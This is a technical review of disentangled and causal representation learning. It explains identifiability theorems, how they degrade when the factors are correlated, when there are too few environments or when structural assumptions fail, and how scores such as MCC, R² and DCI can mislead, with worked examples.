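# Stress-testing representation learning when its assumptions fail: entangled factors, limited domain shift and ambiguous structure

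## What the methods assume and how recovery is scored

Representation learning turns raw data, such as the pixels of a photograph, into a shorter list of numbers for a later program to use. In an ordinary neural network, nobody expects the individual numbers to mean anything. Disentangled and causal representation learning try to make the numbers match the separate quantities that produced the data, such as the size of an object and the angle of the camera. Theorems guarantee this match under certain assumptions about how the data were produced, but users with real data can rarely check them. Researchers have therefore begun to break the assumptions on purpose, in proofs, simulators, laboratory apparatus and language models, to find out how much of the guarantee still holds.

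### The common set-up

Suppose a photographer takes pictures of cups on a plain table, varying only the size of the cup, z₁, and the angle of the camera, z₂. These are the latent factors, quantities that affect every picture but are not recorded. Together, z = (z₁, z₂) determines the image x = g(z), where g is called the mixing function because a typical pixel depends on both factors. A learning algorithm receives only the images and uses them to train an encoder f, which maps each image to a vector of numbers ẑ = f(x), called the codes. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) states the problem in this form, and most work in the field builds on the same two steps, first the factors and then the observation.

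Disentangled representation learning aims to learn codes that each track one factor of variation in the data. If a cup in an image grows and nothing else changes, only one code should change. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) describe this working intuition in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* and note that no formal definition is widely accepted.

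Causal representation learning (CRL) also tries to recover the relations between the factors. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) describes its task as discovering high-level causal variables from low-level observations. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) writes out the usual model, in which each factor has an equation z_j = m_j(parents of z_j, ε_j). The parents are the factors that directly influence z_j, the noise terms ε_j are independent, and the arrows from parents to children never form a loop.

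Suppose the photographer raises the camera for tall cups, so that size influences angle. A disentangled representation holds size in one code and angle in another. A causal representation should also encode that size influences angle, so that we can predict what happens if someone fixes the camera to a tripod. The angle would no longer depend on size, and the cups would stay the same. A statistical model trained to predict a cup's size from the camera's angle would fail on the tripod pictures. Schölkopf and colleagues make the general point that a statistical model's predictions are accurate only while experimental conditions stay the same.

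Papers in this area use "entangled" to describe both factors that are correlated in the data and representations that mix factors together. The photographer's habit makes the factors correlated, whatever encoder is trained. An entangled representation is a fault of the encoder, whose codes might be size plus angle and size minus angle. It can arise even when size and angle are independent in the data.

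### What counts as recovering a factor

Images alone can't determine whether size should be encoded in centimetres or inches, or whether it should be the first code or the second, so theorists ask for recovery up to a stated class of harmless changes. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) defines a model as identifiable if any two settings that produce exactly the same distribution of observations agree up to that class. Joshi and colleagues use a corresponding condition for a single encoder, f(g(z)) = h(z), where h is some transformation in the class. Both definitions concern unlimited data, but identifiability can fail even then. For example, rotating two independent Gaussian factors of equal spread and undoing the rotation inside the mixing function produces exactly the same images.

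Three classes recur. In the examples below, size and angle are both deviations from their average, on a common scale.

| Class of acceptable answer | Permitted transformation h | Acceptable codes for (size, angle) |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation and rescaling | h(z) = PDz, with P a reordering and D a diagonal matrix of non-zero scales | (−2 × angle, 0.5 × size) |
| Element-wise nonlinear | each code is a smooth invertible function of one factor | (angle³, e^size) |
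| Affine | h(z) = Az + b, with A any invertible matrix | (size + angle, size − angle + 3) |

Recovery up to permutation and rescaling is the strictest of these definitions, and any encoder that achieves it also satisfies the other two. Recovery up to an element-wise nonlinear function still gives each factor its own code, but on a distorted scale. Recovery up to an affine map keeps all the information but mixes the factors across codes, so no single code gives the cup's size. That may be enough if the codes will only feed a linear classifier, but changing one factor without affecting the other requires a further step to unmix the codes.

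The permutation-and-rescaling class and the element-wise class are both forms of component-wise recovery. Li and colleagues call block-wise recovery weaker but often more realistic. Suppose two cameras photograph the same cup from different angles. The cup's size and colour are the same in both pictures but the angle differs, so a method that compares the pictures can isolate the pair (size, colour) from the angle, though it may never separate size from colour. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) proves a guarantee of this form for many CRL methods. Factors within a block may stay mixed with each other, but not with factors outside it.

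### Four assumptions behind the guarantees

The six methods that Locatello and colleagues examined assume that the factors are independent, p(z) = p(z₁)p(z₂), so that the size of a cup carries no information about the angle of the camera. All are versions of the variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses each image into a probability distribution over codes and then reconstructs the image from a sample. Each adds pressure towards codes that are independent of one another over the whole dataset. β-VAE puts extra weight on the term that ties the codes to a reference distribution with independent components, while FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise total correlation, a measure of how far a set of variables is from independence. When the factors are independent, this pressure is at least compatible with recovering them. But if the photographer raises the camera for tall cups, an encoder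 that correctly puts size in one code and angle in the other has dependent codes, and training penalises it.

Many causal methods need data from several environments instead of assuming that the factors are independent in the pooled data. The environments could be photo studios, each with its own mix of cups and camera habits. The identifiable VAE (iVAE) of Khemakhem and colleagues takes an extra observed variable as input, such as the studio's name, and assumes that the factors are independent within each studio but that their distributions differ between studios. Their theorem requires nk + 1 distinct values of the extra variable, where n is the number of factors and k is the number of parameters that describe each factor's distribution. Two Gaussian factors whose means and variances both change give n = 2 and k = 2, so the photographer needs five studios.

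Five studios are enough only if the four lists of parameter differences between one reference studio and each of the others are linearly independent. Five studios that stock different cups but all use the same camera position would fail this condition.

Other methods have different requirements. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of simulated scenes, tests a method called Sufficient Change that requires 2n + 1 environments, where n is now the number of factors that vary between environments. Contrastive CRL, a method by Buchholz and colleagues, requires, for each factor, an environment with an intervention on that factor alone. "Limited domain shift" covers any failure to meet such a requirement, whether the environments are too few or too alike.

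A user may also have to supply knowledge of what stays the same. Yao and colleagues show that 30 existing identifiability results are special cases of one recipe: the encoder must keep enough information about the observation, and its codes must respect a known invariance. The invariance differs by family:

- In multiview methods, which compare pictures of one scene, the shared factors have the same value in each picture.
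- In interventional methods with one intervention per factor, some factors keep the same distribution across environments.
- In methods for time series, some factors keep the same rule for getting from one step to the next.
- In domain generalisation, which trains on several environments in the hope of accuracy on a new one, the same predictor should be optimal in all of them.

Yao and colleagues distinguish recovering the factors from recovering the causal graph. The invariance used to recover factors need not be causal, since a symmetry of the data can be enough, but recovering the graph often requires causal assumptions such as interventions.

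In every case the user has to know which observations share the invariance. The invariance must also break as soon as a code picks up anything from outside the shared block. If the two cameras in the earlier example stood at the same angle every time, the angle would be as constant across the pair as the cup's size, and the data would give no reason to leave it out, which is the simplest form of ambiguous structure. Some methods require much more information. The model in *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) assumes that the full causal graph and the target of each intervention are known. CITRIS, a method for video and other sequences by Lippe and colleagues, needs a record of which factor was intervened on at each time step.

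The methods also make assumptions about the mixing function, such as invertibility and freedom from noise. The function is invertible if different factors always give different observations. If the cup were replaced with a plain white ball on a plain background, every camera angle would give the same picture, and no encoder could recover the angle. Mixing is noise-free if the same factors always give the same picture, with no grain or flicker. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, note that contrastive CRL assumes noise-free mixing in its experiments and code, although its theory could be extended to additive noise. The multiview method they test assumes that the mixing functions are smooth and have smooth inverses.

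iVAE is more tolerant. It allows noise, provided that the noise simply adds to the image and is independent of the factors, and it still requires invertibility. Khemakhem and colleagues first extended their theorem to discrete observations as well, then found an error in the proof and withdrew that extension. Real cameras can fall outside even the tolerant version, because the strength of their noise may depend on the scene.

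### Three scores, and one case worked by hand

Scoring recovery requires knowing the true factors, so it is possible only with synthetic data or a tightly controlled apparatus. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers published between 2020 and 2025 on CRL and the closely related field of nonlinear independent component analysis. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) was the main score in 25 of them, R² in nine and DCI in two.

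MCC starts from the correlation of every factor with every code. A matching algorithm then pairs each factor with a different code so as to make the total absolute correlation as large as possible, and MCC is the average over the pairs:

MCC = (1/d) × max over matchings π of Σᵢ |corr(zᵢ, ẑ_π(i))|, for d factors.

The matching keeps the arbitrary order of the codes from affecting the score, and the absolute value does the same for their sign. With Pearson correlation, the score suits recovery up to permutation and rescaling. With Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, it also suits the element-wise nonlinear class.

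R² ignores the question of which code holds what. One fits a regression r that predicts a factor, or a block of factors, from all the codes together, and computes

R² = 1 − Var(z − r(ẑ)) / Var(z).

When the regression is linear, R² measures recovery up to an affine transformation. Chen and colleagues use R² from linear or nonlinear regressions to score block-wise recovery, which allows mixing within a block.

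DCI disentanglement looks at how each code spends its influence. One trains a predictor for every factor and records R_ij, the importance of code i for predicting factor j. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, give the formula. Divide each row of this table by its sum, so that the importances of code i become shares P_ij that add up to 1, and compute

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ P_ij log_d P_ij.

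The sum is minus the entropy of the shares, with the logarithm taken to base d. A code that matters for only one factor has Dᵢ = 1, and a code that matters equally for all factors has Dᵢ = 0. The overall score averages the Dᵢ, giving more weight to codes with more total importance. A companion score, completeness, is computed down the columns. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Isolation to Entanglement* that it is highest when a single feature is enough to predict a given concept.

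Now take two independent factors with mean 0 and variance 1, and an encoder that rotates them by 45 degrees:

ẑ₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and ẑ₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

Each code has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The covariance of z₁ with ẑ₁ is 1/√2, and since both variances are 1, their correlation is also 1/√2, or about 0.71. The other three correlations have the same absolute value, though one is negative. Both possible matchings therefore have a mean absolute correlation of about 0.71, which is the MCC.

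Solving the two equations for the factors gives z₁ = (ẑ₁ − ẑ₂)/√2 and z₂ = (ẑ₁ + ẑ₂)/√2. A linear regression recovers these coefficients with no error, so R² = 1. The same regression gives both codes equal importance for both factors. Half of each code's importance therefore goes to each factor, so the entropy to base 2 is 1 and DCI disentanglement is 0.

The encoder's scores of 0.71, 1 and 0 are all correct, because it has recovered the factors perfectly up to an affine map but has not separated them at all. For two independent factors of equal variance, a rotation by an angle θ gives an MCC equal to the larger of |cos θ| and |sin θ|, which is never below about 0.71. The example is therefore the worst possible rotation, even though its MCC could suggest that the factors are mostly separated. A score can be interpreted only against the class of solutions that the method guarantees. The scores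 also rest on their own assumptions, which correlated factors can violate.

### What makes an evaluation a stress test

Researchers mostly test a new CRL method on synthetic data generated to fit its assumptions, a practice Gamella and colleagues criticize. In the first iVAE experiments, for example, Khemakhem and colleagues generated five factors as time series, cut the series into 40 segments of 1,000 samples to serve as environments, and drew each segment's parameters at random so that the theorem's condition would hold. Eleven segments would have been enough under the nk + 1 rule. iVAE reached an MCC above 0.95, while a plain VAE and two disentangling versions failed to recover the factors. This is good evidence that a real network can learn what the theorem describes, but it does not show how well iVAE would do with four environments or with 40 nearly identical ones.

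From here on, a stress test means breaking one assumption by a known amount while leaving everything else unchanged, and including a control in which the assumption holds. With the cups, one would generate sets of pictures in which size and angle correlate at 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, then train the same method on each set. The run at 0 is the control. Chen and colleagues built their simulator partly for such comparisons, and they list "entangled causal factors, limited domain shifts, or ambiguous structural signals" as hard conditions. The simulator can produce the same scene with enough environments for a given theorem or with too few.

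Many published evaluations under "unmet assumptions" do not meet this standard, including some in *CausalVerse* itself. *CausalVerse* also trains methods on scenes designed for realism, with no constraint on how the data were generated. Several assumptions may fail at once in such a scene, so a low score is useful evidence that the method struggles but does not show why.

The scores can be tested in the same way. Joshi and colleagues build the codes directly from known factors, without training an encoder, using a chosen formula such as the rotation above. They then vary only the correlation between the factors. Because the formula stays fixed, any change in the score is an artefact of the score itself.

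The control matters because a method can fail for two different reasons, which Gamella and colleagues separate. An identifiability theorem typically states that the codes match the factors if the data fit the assumptions and training reaches the optimum of a certain objective on unlimited data. When the codes do not match, at least one of these conditions must have failed. Misspecification means the data do not fit the assumptions, and neither more data nor better training restores the guarantee. Failure of optimisation covers the rest: a network that settles on a poor solution, an unsuitable architecture, badly chosen settings and (loosely) too few samples.

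A method that succeeds on the control and fails on the version that breaks the assumption gives evidence of misspecification. If it fails on both, the experiment gives little evidence about the assumption, because the method did not work even on the control. Gamella and colleagues apply this reasoning to a physical light experiment, with a deterministic simulator of the same apparatus as the control. Like Chen and colleagues, they also train a supervised network with the true factors as labels. If that network recovers the factors from the same images, the images contain the necessary information, so missing information does not explain an unsupervised method's failure to recover them.

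## What the theorems say when an assumption fails

For several assumptions behind identifiability theorems, theorists have worked out what happens when the assumption fails. Some guarantees disappear at the slightest violation, while others degrade gradually or only narrow the answer to a coarser class.

### Independence alone does not identify the factors

If the photographer no longer raises the camera for tall cups, size and angle are independent. Locatello and colleagues proved that even then, with unlimited images, a learner cannot recover the factors from the images without further assumptions. When two or more factors z have a joint density equal to the product of their separate densities, there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, although every component of f(z) depends on every component of z.

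For Gaussian factors of equal spread, f can be a rotation. For uniform factors, a rotation alone would tilt the square they fill. Instead, f can stretch each factor separately until it is Gaussian, rotate the pair, and then squeeze each coordinate back until it is uniform. The new pair still fills the original square uniformly, but both coordinates now mix size with angle.

A second model can use f(z) as its factors and undo f inside the mixing function, so it produces exactly the same images. Both models have independent factors and fit the data perfectly, but an encoder that is disentangled for one is entangled for the other. Even with more images, there is no basis in the data for preferring the model built on size and angle.

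The theorem concerns arbitrary mixing functions, but real ones may have structure that an algorithm can exploit. Every algorithm also has an inductive bias, meaning that it tends to prefer some solutions over others that fit equally well. Locatello and colleagues conclude that success requires both a bias towards particular solutions and data for which those solutions are right. A VAE can therefore do well on a benchmark without contradicting the theorem. But its pressure towards independent codes cannot fully explain that success, and whatever else contributed may be missing from the next dataset.

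### With correlated factors, the right answer fits worse

Locatello and colleagues proved their theorem only for independent factors. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2021) covers correlated factors. Its Proposition 1 concerns models that generate images from codes drawn from a fixed distribution, the prior, whose dimensions are independent. If the true factors are dependent, such a model can match the true distribution of the images only if its codes are entangled.

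If the factors are dependent, codes that separate them are dependent too. The prior requires independent codes, so at least one code must mix factors. The proposition also assumes that a smooth, invertible map turns the factor distribution into the prior, which excludes perfect correlation, where the values of the two factors lie on a line.

The cost of disentanglement is easy to compute for two standard Gaussian factors with correlation ρ = 0.8 and a noise-free, invertible mixing function. A disentangled model with an independent prior can produce only factor distributions of the form q₁(z₁)q₂(z₂). Its average shortfall in log-likelihood is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to this product, which is smallest when q₁ and q₂ are the true distributions of size and angle taken separately. What remains is the mutual information between the factors:

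−½ ln(1 − ρ²) = −½ ln(1 − 0.64) ≈ 0.51 nats per image.

The shortfall over 10,000 images is about 5,100 nats (a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits). It arises because the disentangled model assigns too much probability to tall cups seen from below and short cups seen from above, which the photographer rarely photographs.

An entangled model avoids the loss entirely. Let

ẑ₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√3.6 and ẑ₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√0.4.

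The sum of the factors has variance 2 + 1.6 = 3.6 and the difference has variance 2 − 1.6 = 0.4, so both codes have variance 1. Their covariance is zero, which for Gaussian variables means independence. The codes fit the prior exactly, but one measures the combination of a tall cup and a high camera, and the other measures departures from the photographer's habit of pairing them.

In the theorem of Locatello and colleagues, the right answer fits the data as well as wrong ones do, but here it fits worse, and its total disadvantage grows with every added image. The disadvantage per image depends heavily on the correlation. The same formula gives 0.05 nats at a correlation of 0.3, 0.22 at 0.6 and 0.83 at 0.9. When the correlation is weak, some other bias of the network could plausibly outweigh this disadvantage.

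The proposition describes the best possible likelihood. A real VAE maximises a lower bound on the likelihood, and its architecture also influences which solution it learns, so Träuble and colleagues also trained several thousand models. A prior that can learn correlations removes the penalty on disentangled models, but the likelihood again cannot distinguish them from entangled ones, because a disentangled model with correlated codes and an entangled model with independent codes fit equally well. Choosing between them requires another kind of information, most commonly data from several environments.

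### Where 2n + 1 environments come from

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, proved the result that many later theorems build on when they state how many environments are needed. As in iVAE, the factors must be independent within each environment and change in distribution between environments, while the mixing function stays the same. With 2n + 1 sufficiently different environments for n factors, unlimited data determine each factor up to an element-wise nonlinear function.

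The number comes from counting unknowns. Suppose a learned model with codes y₁ and y₂ fits the images from every studio, and write the true factors as functions of the codes, z₁ = v₁(y) and z₂ = v₂(y). Let qᵢ be the log density of factor i in a given studio, with first and second derivatives qᵢ′ and qᵢ″. The log density of the codes equals q₁ + q₂ plus a term for the stretching of space by v, which is the same in every studio. Because the codes are independent within a studio, their log density is a function of y₁ plus a function of y₂. Differentiating once with respect to each code therefore gives zero on that side, and the other side becomes

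a₁q₁″ + b₁q₁′ + a₂q₂″ + b₂q₂′ = c.

Here aᵢ is the product of the two partial derivatives of vᵢ, bᵢ is its mixed second derivative, and c contains all the terms that do not vary between studios. If a₁ and a₂ are zero everywhere, each true factor depends on only one code, which is the desired conclusion.

Each studio gives one such equation, with its own values of q′ and q″ but the same a, b and c. Subtracting the equation for a reference studio removes c and leaves four unknowns. Four more studios force these to be zero, provided that their four lists of differences in (q₁′, q₂′, q₁″, q₂″) from the reference studio are linearly independent at every point. The argument therefore uses five studios for two factors. For n factors, there are n first derivatives and n second derivatives, so it uses 2n + 1 studios.

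The independence condition can fail however many studios there are. Suppose the studios differ in their average cup size and camera angle, but the factors are Gaussian with the same spread everywhere. The second derivative of a Gaussian log density is −1/variance, so it is the same in every studio, and half of the required variation is missing. If we rotate the two factors by 45 degrees, the codes are still independent Gaussians within every studio and only their means change, so data from these studios cannot separate size from angle.

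Hyvärinen and colleagues prove this more generally for distributions in an exponential family (a class that includes the Gaussian) when the environment affects each factor through a single parameter. They remark that a Gaussian whose mean and variance both change is too simple, but it satisfies their condition, because changes in the two parameters move the pair (q′, q″) in different directions. The number of studios needed is then five, the same number that Khemakhem and colleagues require in this case.

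The factors can still be partly recovered when the environments vary too little. In the single-parameter case, n + 1 suitably different environments determine a fixed function of each factor up to a linear transformation. When only the means shift, that function is the factor itself, so the learner recovers the factors up to an affine transformation instead of an element-wise one.

Having 2n + 1 environments is sufficient under the theorem, but methods don't necessarily fail with fewer. With four studios instead of five, the equations allow non-zero values of a and b at each point, but those values would also have to fit together as the derivatives of one smooth function, and sometimes no such function exists. Simulations that vary the number of environments can show what happens with fewer than 2n + 1.

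The required number of environments falls when few factors change. *Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2022) requires 2m + 1 environments when only m of the factors vary between them. If two of ten factors vary, the requirement is five environments instead of 21. The two changing factors can then be recovered individually, but the other eight only as a block.

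The number of environments required rises if the factors influence one another within an environment, because the cross-derivatives of the log density no longer vanish and each linked pair adds an unknown. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, require 2n + e + 1 environments for this part of their proof, where n is the number of factors and e is the number of pairs that remain dependent once all the other factors are known. If size and angle are the only factors and are linked, that makes six. To find the direction of the arrow between them, they also use third derivatives, which raises the count to eight, and they assume that each factor is a function of its parents plus Gaussian noise.

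Even then, recovery is incomplete, because a factor may stay mixed with any of its parents that is also a parent of all the factor's children. For example, if size influences angle and angle influences nothing, the code for size is unmixed, but the code for angle may still be mixed with size.

### Interventions, one factor at a time or several

Interventions are a more concrete source of variety than the derivative conditions, which are hard to picture and even harder to check. A perfect intervention on a factor removes its dependence on its parents but may leave it random, as when someone sets the camera angle by rolling dice. A soft intervention only changes how the factor depends on its parents.

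Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, studied linear mixing of factors with linear causal relations. They proved that one perfect intervention on each of the d factors, plus an observational environment without any intervention, is enough to recover the factors and their graph. They also proved that fewer than d can fail, and a two-factor example of theirs shows why. Let Z₂ influence Z₁ through Z₁ = −Z₂ + ε₁, and let the two observed variables be

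X₁ = −2Z₁ + 2Z₂ and X₂ = 2Z₁ − Z₂.

The only intervention reduces the variance of Z₂ from 1 to ¼. Substituting for Z₁ gives

X₁ = −2ε₁ + 4Z₂ and X₂ = 2ε₁ − 3Z₂.

The noise ε₁ and the factor Z₂ are independent in both environments, so a model with ε₁ and Z₂ as two unrelated factors fits all the observed data. Because no environment has changed the mechanism that sets Z₁, the learner can treat ε₁ as a factor. A perfect intervention on Z₁ would expose the mistake. The supposed factor ε₁ equals Z₁ + Z₂, which would then depend on Z₂, and an intervention is not allowed to create a link that was absent before.

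The lower bound holds for the worst-case choice of intervention targets. If the only intervention in a two-factor system targets Z₁, the graph can be recovered, but preliminary computations by Squires and colleagues suggest that the numerical values cannot.

Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) showed in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* that d interventions also suffice for nonlinear mixing functions, provided that the factors are Gaussian and their causal relations linear. The factors can be recovered up to order and scale if the interventions are perfect, but soft interventions reveal only which factors are ancestors of which, not the factors themselves or the full graph, even if the mixing is linear.

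An experimenter with hundreds of factors may not be able to target each one separately. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, show that for d factors, a number of environments proportional to log d is enough if each intervention targets several factors at once, even when the targets are unknown. The environments must be designed so that, for any two factors, one environment intervenes on the first but not the second, and another does the reverse.

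For 16 factors, we need 16 such lists from as few environments as possible. Two different lists of the same length never contain each other, and the number of possible lists is largest when each includes about half the environments. Five environments give at most 10 lists, the number of ways to choose two from five. Six give 20, the number of ways to choose three from six. Six environments are therefore enough for 16 factors, compared with 16 when each environment targets only one factor, and each of the six can target eight factors. For 1,000 factors, the same calculation gives 13 environments.

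The method depends on interventions that freeze their targets at a constant. A frozen factor contributes no variance, so the observed data in that environment vary only along the other factors' directions. To isolate the direction for cup size, Lee and colleagues take every environment in which size varies and find the directions they all share. Every other factor is frozen in at least one of these environments, so only the direction for size is left.

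The method requires the mixing to be linear and free of noise, because noise such as camera grain would add variance in the directions where freezing a factor should leave none. It also needs an observational environment and, to recover the graph, observational data at two noise scales, with a different ratio between the two variances for every factor. In the formal set-up every environment comes at both scales, so 16 factors require 14 datasets, not many fewer than the 17 of a single-target design. The saving becomes substantial only with many more factors. It also does not carry over directly to nonlinear mixing, since Buchholz and colleagues assume that an intervened factor keeps some randomness, which a frozen factor does not.

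The table applies each count to 16 factors.

| Source | Type of variation | Environments for 16 factors | What unlimited data determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyvärinen and colleagues | All factors change, independent within each environment | 33 | Each factor, on a distorted scale |
| Kong and colleagues | Only four factors change, independent within each environment | 9 | The four separately, the other 12 as a block |
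| Ng and colleagues | Factors linked in a causal chain, mechanisms change | At least 48 | Each factor, possibly mixed with certain parents |
| Squires and colleagues | One perfect intervention per factor, linear mixing | 16, plus observational | Each factor, up to order and scale |
| Lee and colleagues | Several frozen factors per environment, linear noiseless mixing | 6, plus observational, at two noise scales | Each factor, up to order and scale |

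### When an assumption nearly holds

Real data seldom satisfy any of these conditions exactly, so a guarantee is useful in practice only if a small violation causes a small error. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (Buchholz and Schölkopf, 2024) shows that some guarantees lack this property. One existing theorem guarantees that Gaussian factors can be identified up to a linear transformation if the mixing function is piecewise linear, like the functions that many neural networks compute. But piecewise linear functions can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely, including a swirl that rotates each point by an angle depending on its distance from the centre. Such a swirl leaves a standard Gaussian distribution unchanged, so data mixed by a piecewise linear approximation of it look almost exactly like unmixed data.

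Buchholz and Schölkopf tested this case with a VAE that started from the true mixing function and its inverse. Training moved it away from the correct solution towards a simple rotation or reflection of the data. The factors were identifiable in theory, but the difference in fit was too small to overcome the network's bias towards simple functions.

They then prove that a different assumption is robust. A local isometry is a mixing function that preserves small distances and angles, as rolling up a sheet of paper does. If the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, a local isometry allows recovery up to order and sign. Let Θ measure how far the mixing function departs from this ideal, by comparing its local behaviour (and that of its inverse) with a pure rotation and aggregating over all factor values. Their result has the form

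MCC ≥ 1 − CΘ²,

where C does not depend on the mixing function.

The proof first uses a result from the mathematics of elastic materials, which implies that a map close to some rotation at every point is close to a single rotation overall. The most nearly isometric model that fits the data therefore has codes that are a linear transformation of the factors plus a small error. Linear independent component analysis then separates the factors, and Buchholz and Schölkopf show that it still works when the error is small and nonlinear.

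Halving the departure cuts the maximum loss in MCC that the theorem allows to a quarter. If C were 10, a departure of 0.1 would guarantee an MCC of at least 0.9, but with a departure of 0.4 the bound would be −0.6, which guarantees nothing. Nobody knows C for a real dataset. There is some reason to expect small departures in practice, since certain random functions become nearly isometric as the number of observed variables grows.

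The result covers violations of only one assumption. The factors must still be exactly independent, so it does not apply to the correlated factors in Proposition 1. Buchholz and Schölkopf leave approximate independence as an open question.

*Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) relaxes a different assumption by allowing noise that depends on the factors, as camera noise may, and observations that remain dependent even when all the factors are known. It proves that, under controlled violations, the space the factors span can be recovered exactly, and so can the individual factors if the structure is also sparse. Outside those conditions, it bounds the error only for the space as a whole. A user could then rely approximately on the information in the codes taken together, but not on any single code.

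### Finite data and trained networks

All the results above except those of Lee and colleagues assume unlimited data. For a linear model, they bound the error in the estimated mixing matrix. Their bound shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four times as much data. The earlier bound they cite, for single-target interventions, shrinks with the fourth root, so halving it takes 16 times as much.

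Recovering the graph is harder, because weak causal links can't be distinguished from sampling error. The weakest link must exceed a constant multiple of √(d² ln(pn)/n), where d is the number of factors, p the number of observed variables and n the number of samples. With 16 factors, 1,000 observed variables and 100,000 samples, the expression is about 0.22, but the theorem doesn't specify the constant that multiplies it.

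In simulations by Squires and colleagues with five factors and ten observed variables, the estimates improved steadily as the sample grew from 2,500 to 250,000. They also built a simulation from measurements of gene activity in 90,000 lung cancer cells. The effects in that simulation were smaller, and they used between one million and 100 million simulated samples to recover the model.

For nonlinear mixing, *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) derives bounds on the number of samples needed. It still requires sufficiently diverse environments and assumes that the optimisation problem is well behaved. The bounds therefore address having too few samples, but not having too few environments or training that converges to a poor solution.

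None of these theorems can be used to predict the error of a given trained network on a given dataset, because the constants are unknown and the size of the violation usually depends on the unobserved factors. Even the robust result of Buchholz and Schölkopf requires finding the most nearly isometric model that fits the data, a non-convex problem that they describe as difficult to optimise in practice.

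Retraining the network and comparing the codes does not show whether they match the factors that produced the data. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) separates these two properties. Statistical identifiability, which is how Khemakhem and colleagues define identifiability, requires only that equally good models agree with one another. Structural identifiability requires that they also match the factors that produced the data. Unlike the paper's theorem for statistical identifiability, its theorem for structural identifiability requires perfect reconstruction of the observations. Two training runs on the photographer's pictures could agree closely on a code for "tall cup, high camera" and both be wrong, because cup height and camera height are separate factors.

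## Audits of the scores used to judge recovery

Theorems cannot predict how well a particular network will recover the factors, so researchers rely on scores, but the scores can be wrong. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, pointed out that an earlier score gave 100% to an encoder that had separated all but one of the factors. The score was the accuracy of a classifier that had to identify which factor was the same across a group of images. When none of the separated factors was the same, the classifier could identify the missing factor by elimination.

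Joshi and colleagues audited the scores now in use, mainly MCC, R² and DCI disentanglement. Because they construct the codes by formula, poor training cannot explain a wrong score. Most of their experiments use 1,000 samples, five factors and five random seeds. They tested four properties:

- The score of a fixed encoder should not change with the correlation between the factors.
- It should be 1 if the encoder recovers every factor that varies independently, and lower if any is missing.
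- It should not change when an encoder has more codes but separates the factors no better or worse.
- It should be close to 0 for codes that are unrelated to the factors.

No score in the audit has all four properties. The failures include both false positives (high scores for encoders that have not recovered the factors in the promised sense) and false negatives (low scores for encoders that have).

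Joshi and colleagues first scored a perfect encoder, one that stores a rescaled copy of each factor in its own code. MCC and R² stayed close to 1 however the factors were related. DCI disentanglement fell below 1 when one factor was an exact function of another, such as z₂ = z₁³, and more data did not remove the drop. Either code then predicts both factors, so a tree-based predictor divides its importance between the codes even though the encoder has not mixed the factors.

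### Correlated factors

Suppose the photographer's encoder produces the codes size + 0.5 × angle and angle + 0.5 × size, with both factors scaled to variance 1. If ε is the weight on the wrong factor (here 0.5) and ρ the correlation between the factors, the derivation by Joshi and colleagues gives, for these two factors,

MCC = (1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ).

The numerator is the covariance of size with its code, and the denominator is the code's standard deviation. As ρ approaches 1, both approach 1 + ε, so MCC approaches 1. When angle is almost a copy of size, adding some angle to the code for size hardly lowers the code's correlation with size. The encoder is as entangled as before, and its code for size will still shift when the camera moves.

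Joshi and colleagues state this result for linearly entangled encoders in general, but it has exceptions. For the 45-degree rotation, whose codes are proportional to the sum and difference of the factors, MCC falls as the correlation rises.

| Correlation of size and angle | MCC for size + 0.5 × angle, angle + 0.5 × size | MCC for size + angle, size − angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
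| 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

In the audit's experiments, which used random mixing matrices, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) generally rose with the correlation between factors, and the bias grew with the number of factors. A code that outputs the difference between two nearly equal factors is an exception, because that difference is only weakly correlated with either factor. This exception matters because sum-and-difference codes are one solution that fits an independent prior when the factors are correlated.

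DCI disentanglement has the opposite problem. With ten factors, it was close to zero even for moderately entangled encoders. Joshi and colleagues call this a false negative because the codes still contain all the information about the factors. That is fair if a method is meant to recover the factors only up to an affine map, but a score near zero is correct if the method is meant to separate them. Either way, the score does not show whether the factors are mixed together in the codes or missing from them.

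R² is more robust to correlation. A linear regression on all the codes can undo any invertible linear mixing, however correlated the factors are, so R² is 1 throughout the table. For the same reason, R² cannot distinguish either encoder from one that separates size and angle. The audit's checklist recommends R² for correlated factors. This is sound advice for an affine guarantee, but R² does not test whether the factors are separated, which is the main claim of a component-wise guarantee.

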